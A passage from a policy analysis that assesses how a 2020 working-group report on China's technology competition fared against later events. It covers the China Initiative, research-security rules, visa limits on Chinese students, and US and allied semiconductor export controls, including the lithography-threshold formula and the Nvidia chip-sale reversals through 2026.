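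"Meeting the China Challenge" also pointed to quantum information science, where American researchers could not work with Chinese ones because of possible military uses, yet China was in a position to overtake the United States. This shows that China could advance without American partners, but not how much faster it would have moved with them.

### Prosecutions, new rules and a new science agreement

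The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in 2018 to stop economic espionage, but according to Xie and colleagues, it mostly targeted academics of Chinese origin over lapses such as failing to disclose Chinese ties on grant applications. The department openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and charged about two dozen. One of those charged was Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, whose laboratory closed after his arrest in January 2021. Prosecutors dropped all charges against him a year later.

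The department ended the initiative on 23 February 2022 and adopted a broader strategy against threats from foreign states, according to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*. The next day Thorp (2022), the editor of the *Science* journals, wrote in *The China Initiative must end* that the initiative had found very little evidence of trade secrets reaching China. Spying is hard to detect, so this doesn't prove there was none. But the failed cases bear out the Working Group's fear that investigators who did not understand research would accuse innocent people.

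Disclosure rules became stricter and more uniform, much as the group had advised. A presidential memorandum of January 2021 required agencies to standardize their disclosure forms and universities with more than $50 million a year in federal science funding to set up research security programs. The CHIPS and Science Act then barred members of "malign" foreign talent programs from federal research awards and required security training. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) lists a separate office for research security.

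The two governments also renewed their 1979 science and technology agreement in December 2024. The Quincy Institute reports that the new version requires reciprocity, tightens oversight of data and creates a binding way to settle disputes. These are the kinds of safeguards the Working Group had in mind, but by then scientists were already working together less. Papers with both American and Chinese authors fell from about 55,000 in 2017 to 45,000 in 2022. Over a decade, joint work on advanced neural networks fell by 54%, while joint work on genetics and epidemiology grew by 78%. Joint work on water treatment and urban transport also fell by 46%, so the decline was not limited to sensitive fields.

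### Did Chinese-born scientists leave?

Xie and colleagues tracked returns to China through the affiliations on 2.3 million papers. By 2018, three to five times as many scientists were returning each year as in 2005–2010, depending on their seniority and field. By 2021, it was five to six times as many in most fields. The rise began well before the China Initiative, although it sped up afterwards. The researchers did not adjust for the number of Chinese scientists working in the United States, so some of the increase may reflect growth in that group. Returns of junior life scientists slowed after 2018, which fits poorly with the theory that investigations drove people out, because the National Institutes of Health (NIH) was investigating life scientists especially hard.

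The same team surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities in 2021–2022. Of the respondents, 61% had thought about leaving the United States, and 45% of those who had held federal grants now wanted to avoid applying for them. The respondents were not a random sample, and the researchers warned that the results probably exaggerate the harm. They noted that very few scientists had actually left, relative to the size of the community.

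The strongest study of the damage, *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024), compared the research output of 35,140 American life scientists who had written papers with colleagues in China with that of 78,086 whose foreign co-authors were all from other countries. After the NIH began its investigations in 2018, the first group's biomedical publications fell by 2.1% relative to the second group's, and citations to those publications fell by about 10%. The gap opened in 2019, before the pandemic, although the pandemic may have affected later years. The researchers also found weaker evidence that the first group became more likely to emigrate. Three of the four researchers worked at UC San Diego, one of them in the school that Cowhey had led, but their comparison is more convincing than a survey because it measures what scientists did. It shows real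 harm to American science, which one would still have to weigh against any leaks the investigations prevented.

Stay rates give little sign that new graduates are leaving in large numbers. The 83% rate for 2023 covers people who finished their doctorates between 2016 and 2019, just before or during the China Initiative, and it matches the Working Group's earlier figure. The ten-year rate fell from 90% to 85%, but it covers an older group of graduates, some of whom may have left for better jobs in China.

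### Visas and the case for tighter limits

None of these studies covers the visa policies of 2025 and 2026. In May 2020 President Trump barred graduate students and researchers with ties to Chinese institutions that support military-civil fusion, and President Biden kept the ban. It exempted undergraduates, so it was fairly close to the targeted screening that the Working Group recommended. The second Trump administration went further in May 2025, when it announced that it would revoke the visas of Chinese students who had Communist Party connections or studied critical fields, though Trump later said that Chinese students were welcome.

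In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security limited foreign students to four years unless the government grants an extension, according to People's Daily's *Trump administration to limit international students' stay to 4 years* (2026). Doctorates usually take longer than that, so the rule most affects the researchers the Working Group wanted to keep. Chinese nationals were already receiving fewer student visas. LaChance's *Student Visas From China and India Cut in Half Under Trump* (2026) quotes a count of 40,034, down 34% from 61,075 in 2024.

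The administration said its new rule would combat visa fraud and strengthen national security, according to Quaggin's *US to toughen up visa regulations for Chinese journalists, foreign students* (2026). People's Daily's *Will fewer Chinese students make the US 'safer'?* (2026) quoted the Center for Immigration Studies, which favors lower immigration, as saying that fewer visas for Chinese students would "greatly benefit American students and national security". The proposed Secure Campus Act of 2020 would have barred Chinese nationals from graduate study in science and technology.

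ITIF (2020) argued in more detail for relying less on foreign doctorate holders. It held that China had sent some students as commercial spies, that graduates often went on to work for Chinese competitors, and that the share of foreign doctorate holders who left within a year had risen from 17% in 2008 to 19% in 2015. It wanted Congress to train more Americans instead, starting by at least doubling the number of NSF graduate fellowships.

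The rise from 17% to 19% is small and covers all countries, so it is weak evidence about China. The security argument is stronger. Even with a stay rate of 83%, about 2,700 of the 15,800 Chinese citizens who earned doctorates in 2017–2019 had left the United States by 2023, according to NCSES's *Most U.S.-Trained Science and Engineering Doctorate Recipients on Temporary Visas Remain* (2025). A few of them in the right laboratories could matter a great deal to China's military, and no visa officer can reliably identify them in advance.

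The Working Group also wanted more American students in science and proposed generous financial aid for them. But it doubted that American students could quickly replace a sharp loss of foreign students, and training a scientist takes many years. Tighter limits on foreign students would do the least harm if the government expanded domestic training first. Instead, the administration capped how long foreign students could stay in the same year that it asked Congress to cut NSF's budget by more than half.

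## How to control chip technology with allies, and what governments did

Chip technology is easier to control than research because chip factories depend on large, complicated machines that only a few companies can build. The Working Group therefore wanted stricter limits on it. It wanted the United States and its allies to deny every Chinese company, private or state-owned, the equipment for making advanced chips. But it wanted American firms to keep selling finished chips to Chinese companies for civilian uses, still subject to export controls.

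### Why sell the chips but not the machines

The case for this split came largely from *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan and Flynn, 2020), published by the Brookings Institution and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University. A leading chip factory cost more than $10 billion, and equipment could make up as much as 80% of that. Companies in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan held over 90% of the world equipment market, and Chinese companies held about 2%.

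The tightest bottleneck was photolithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Only ASML of the Netherlands and Nikon of Japan sold photolithography machines for chips at 90 nm or below, and only ASML made the most advanced type, which uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light.

The Working Group identified chip design software as another bottleneck, since American companies produced more than 95% of it. CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* also treated equipment and design software as chokepoints. But the Working Group concentrated on equipment, and said only in a footnote that software and design services might need controls too.

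Khan and Flynn estimated that a strict equipment ban would reduce Chinese companies' share of world chipmaking capacity from 15.2% to 10.6%. Adjusted for how advanced the chips were, the share would fall from 3% to 0.2%. They assumed that China could not maintain its imported machines for long without foreign help, so its more advanced factories would eventually close. They cited as a precedent Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese chipmaker that stopped production after the United States restricted exports to it in 2018 and foreign suppliers withdrew their staff. But Jinhua was still installing its equipment, so it was a poor guide to what experienced factories could do without foreign help.

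Khan and Flynn thought broad controls on chips might have to wait until equipment controls had limited China's chipmaking capacity, because an earlier ban would push Chinese buyers towards Chinese chipmakers and give those factories the customers they needed to improve. In the meantime, democracies could keep selling finished chips but refuse to supply the Chinese military or surveillance agencies.

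This plan depends on telling civilian buyers from military ones, but the Working Group had warned that China was erasing that distinction. A company could buy chips for an online shopping service and later rent the computers containing them to a weapons laboratory. The Working Group did not explain how an American seller would find out.

### Why the plan needed allies

The United States could not enforce an equipment ban alone, because Chinese factories could buy many machines from Dutch or Japanese companies instead. Khan and Flynn argued that those companies would lose little in the long run. If China built fewer factories, other countries would build more to meet the same demand for chips, and would need the same machines. This argument fails if Chinese subsidies pay for factories that nobody would otherwise build, because the equipment makers would then lose those sales for good. Khan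 and Flynn accepted that there would be short-run losses and suggested joint research funding as compensation.

The Working Group proposed a permanent consortium of a few technologically advanced democracies. Its members would jointly identify critical technologies, align their export controls and investment screening, and work with scientific organizations on research guidelines. The Working Group thought this was necessary because the United States was no longer the dominant market for new technology. Closing the American market to a product could once cripple it, but now its makers could find customers elsewhere.

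Governments already had a forum for export controls, the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members agree on a common list of weapons and dual-use goods. But it has about 40 members, including Russia, and any one of them can block a change to the list, so a smaller group could act faster. The Working Group did not say how that group's members would share the costs if, for example, ASML lost far more business than its American counterparts.

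### The 45 nm mistake

The Working Group wanted stricter controls on equipment for making advanced AI chips "at or below 45nm". It described this as the size of a transistor and credited the figure to Wassenaar, but the Wassenaar figure measures what a lithography machine can print, not the size of a transistor.

The European Union's control list shows the difference. The list implements Wassenaar's controls, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/2199* (2019). In the version that the Official Journal of the European Union (2022) printed, a machine needs a license if it uses light with a wavelength below 193 nm or if its resolution, the smallest pattern it can print, is 45 nm or less. The list calculates resolution with a formula:

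resolution = 0.35 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The best machines short of EUV are immersion machines, which put water between the lens and the silicon to widen that cone. They use light of 193 nm and have a numerical aperture of 1.35:

0.35 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 50 nm

The formula gives 50 nm for an immersion machine, which is above the 45 nm threshold, so the control did not cover it. Reaching 45 nm would require a numerical aperture of about 1.5, which is physically impossible with water.

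In practice, immersion machines print much finer patterns than the formula implies. In *Litho World & Commerce*, Graphien (2023), a pseudonymous writer with decades in the chip industry, put the lowest usable factor at 0.27 instead of 0.35, which gives a resolution of about 38 nm. Factories can make even finer patterns by printing a single layer in several passes. Chipmakers used three or four passes on the most difficult layers of the first 7 nm chips, which are several generations beyond the 45 nm node.

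The European list already used the 0.35 factor in January 2022, before the American rules of October 2022. Graphien nevertheless blamed the factor on the American officials who wrote those rules, saying they had misunderstood lithography. Khan and Flynn had warned in a footnote in April 2020 that the existing controls covered EUV machines but missed the more advanced immersion machines, and had called for governments to close the loophole. The Working Group cited their paper but left out the warning.

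The two meanings of 45 nm lead to very different policies. A 45 nm limit on machine resolution, calculated by the Wassenaar method, would have added almost nothing to the existing list, while a 45 nm limit on chips would have covered technology that entered mass production in 2007. By Khan and Flynn's count, eight Chinese chipmakers had or planned capacity at 45 nm or below in 2019, but only one at 16 nm or below. A ban that affected all eight would have been hard to reconcile with the Working Group's preference for a "small yard".

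### October 2022: restricting the chips as well

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports of chipmaking equipment and finished AI chips to China. The equipment controls were narrower than a 45 nm limit on chips, and targeted factories making processors that used advanced transistor designs or were made at 14/16 nm or below, working memory at 18 nm or below, or storage memory with at least 128 layers. The bureau also required Americans to get a license before helping such factories in China, even if no American goods were involved.

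On finished chips, it was much stricter than the Working Group. The original test had two parts, and a chip needed a license only if it met both:

- Its performance score was at least 4,800. The score is the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.
- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

Nvidia's A100, a chip widely used to train AI models, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the limit, and it transfers data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia therefore needed a license to sell it to anyone in China, and officials would normally refuse to grant one. If the government had followed the Working Group's advice, Nvidia could have sold the A100 to a Chinese shopping or video company but not to the army. The Working Group would still have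 denied China the machines to make a similar chip.

The Bureau of Industry and Security gave its reasons in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), which revised the equipment rules a year later. The bureau said advanced chips and supercomputers helped with developing weapons of mass destruction and with surveillance, and that AI could make military planning and decisions faster and more accurate. It also cited military-civil fusion, which makes it hard to trust a buyer's promise of civilian use. Sullivan had announced a broader change of aim in September 2022, saying the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies but now needed as large a lead as possible in advanced chips.

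Sullivan's aim makes little sense if China can buy the best chips. Training a large AI model takes thousands of fast chips working together, whoever made them. The AI chapter of "Meeting the China Challenge" discusses data, talent, open research and technical standards at length, but not the computing power used to train models. It calls chips "foundational to AI" but treats them mainly as a supply chain to protect. This was a serious omission even in November 2020. Six months earlier, OpenAI had described GPT-3, a language model for which much of the improvement came from larger scale and more computing power.

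There is little evidence that the report influenced these rules. Some members of the Working Group had joined the administration, but the rules contradicted the group's advice on finished chips, and the plan for equipment was older than the report. The Dutch government had already stopped ASML from shipping an EUV machine to China after American pressure in 2019. A CSET paper by Khan that December proposed that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan coordinate their controls on lithography. Khan later worked on technology policy at the White House and the Commerce Department, so his ideas had a more direct route into government than the report's.

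### The allies follow

The United States imposed chip export controls in October 2022 without its allies, although the Working Group had wanted them to act together. Companies complained to the Bureau of Industry and Security that foreign competitors could take the lost sales, and that customers would "design out" American parts to avoid the rules. The bureau replied that it was still seeking agreement through the Wassenaar Arrangement, but that the security concerns were too urgent to wait.

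Japan and the Netherlands adopted their own controls in 2023. Japan required licenses for 23 types of chipmaking equipment from July, and the Dutch restrictions on ASML's newer immersion machines took effect in September. The Dutch rule fixed the error in the Wassenaar formula by lowering the factor from 0.35 to 0.25. The formula now gives an immersion machine a resolution of 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 36 nm, well within the limit for controlled machines.

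The Dutch also added a test for overlay, which is how accurately a machine places one pattern on top of another. Overlay matters when a factory prints one layer in several passes, because small errors in position can ruin the chip. The rule covered machines with an overlay error of 1.5 nm or less, so ASML could still sell the 1980Di, a slightly older immersion model.

That model was good enough to make 7 nm chips. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7 nm processor made by the Chinese company SMIC. Graphien explained how a factory could make such chips with machines whose specifications seemed too inaccurate. Factories usually send a wafer, the silicon disc that holds the chips, through several machines. This is convenient but nearly doubles the overlay error, which is the misalignment between a chip's layers. A factory can instead keep the most difficult layers on one machine, measure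 more often and redo faulty patterns. This makes production slower and more expensive, but a company with state support may accept that.

Washington got its allies' cooperation partly by claiming the power to regulate their exports if they refused. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its own controls to lithography machines with an overlay error of up to 2.4 nm. Foreign products normally escape American export rules if they contain only a small share of controlled American parts. For these machines, the bureau reduced the permitted share to zero, so a Dutch machine with any such part could need an American license unless the Dutch government controlled it too. In September 2024 the Netherlands took over the licensing of the older models.

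The 2023 rule also shows that officials can restore a control after lifting it. The United States had lifted controls on a type of etching equipment in 2015 because countries outside Wassenaar were selling it. In 2023, the bureau restricted the most precise versions, which only Wassenaar members produced. This fits Sacks's condition that a control should cover technology the buyer cannot get elsewhere.

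The consortium of democracies never took charge of chip controls. In December 2025 the Trump administration launched Pax Silica, a partnership on supply chains for chips and AI, but it soon included Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which are not democracies. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan made the important decisions on chipmaking equipment by bargaining directly.

### Selling chips to China again

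Nvidia responded to the 2022 test with the A800, which was as fast as the A100 but transferred data at only 400 gigabytes per second. The Bureau of Industry and Security closed this loophole in October 2023 with a companion rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. The rule dropped the data-transfer condition and added limits on weaker chips that had a lot of computing power for their size. Nvidia then designed the H20 to stay within the new limits.

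| Nvidia chip | Performance score | Treatment for sales to China |
|---|---:|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | Restricted from October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | Sold until the October 2023 revision |
| H20 | 2,368 | Restricted in April 2025; government agreed to license sales in July 2025 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | Eligible for case-by-case licenses from January 2026 |

The controls tightened until mid-2025. In December 2024 the Biden administration restricted the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and more types of chipmaking equipment. The Trump administration at first tightened the controls further by requiring a license to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025. In July it decided to allow the sales, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from them. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government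 received 25%.

The Commerce Department put this into a rule in January 2026. Officials could consider licenses for chips with scores below 21,000 and memory speeds under a set limit. Sellers had to get the chips tested in the United States, and could ship no more than half as many to China as to American customers. The H200's score is more than three times that of the A100, which the United States considered too dangerous to sell to China in 2022.

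Washington also reversed its policy on design software, the other bottleneck that the Working Group had identified. It restricted sales to China in May 2025 and lifted the restrictions in July as part of a trade truce in which China eased its limits on rare-earth exports. This gave China reason to expect that other security controls might also be negotiable.

Some members of Congress tried to limit the president's freedom to approve chip sales. The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before Chinese ones, but Congress left it out of the annual defense bill in December 2025. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China much as it can block arms sales.

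The new policy resembles the Working Group's proposal in that Washington still restricts the chipmaking machines but allows some sales of finished chips. The argument for it is also similar. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to become "addicted" to American technology. But the Working Group had proposed a stable policy of selling chips for civilian uses, without a payment to the government for each sale.

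China had also changed since 2020. After the United States allowed sales of the H20 again, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying it, partly to protect domestic chipmakers. Khan and Flynn had assumed that Chinese companies would keep buying foreign chips if they could, and had warned that a ban would help Chinese chipmakers. But after three years of American restrictions, Beijing had good reason not to depend on American suppliers again. Uninterrupted sales might have preserved China's dependence, but resuming them was not enough to restore it.

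### Has China replaced American equipment?

David Goldman thought the equipment controls would achieve very little. He predicted in Asia Times in 2020 that China would "de-Americanize" chip production "sooner or later (and probably sooner)", and that the controls would only modestly raise China's investment costs. He described the sale of finished chips as a concession that would help Chinese companies build 5G networks around the world.

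SMIC's 7 nm processor seemed to support him, but SMIC made it with imported machines. China spent about $50 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, more than any other country, according to the industry association SEMI, and much of that went to foreign suppliers. China's output of advanced AI chips was also limited. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 such chips that year. Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked, though he also warned that China was catching up quickly.

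By the end of 2025, China was making a serious effort to replace foreign chipmaking equipment. In December, Reuters reported that the government was requiring chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers, and that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. The prototype could generate the necessary light but had not produced a working chip, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for that.

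Goldman was right that China would try to remove American equipment from its factories, and the controls gave it a much stronger reason to do so. But he underestimated how long this would take and how much damage the delay would do. A shortage of advanced chips also limits how many AI models Chinese companies can train and run, and in November 2026 Ahmed still thought export controls might help keep Chinese models up to nine months behind. Khan and Flynn were closer to the truth about EUV, where China still had no usable replacement five years after their paper. But they were too confident that China could not keep advancing with the older machines it already had.
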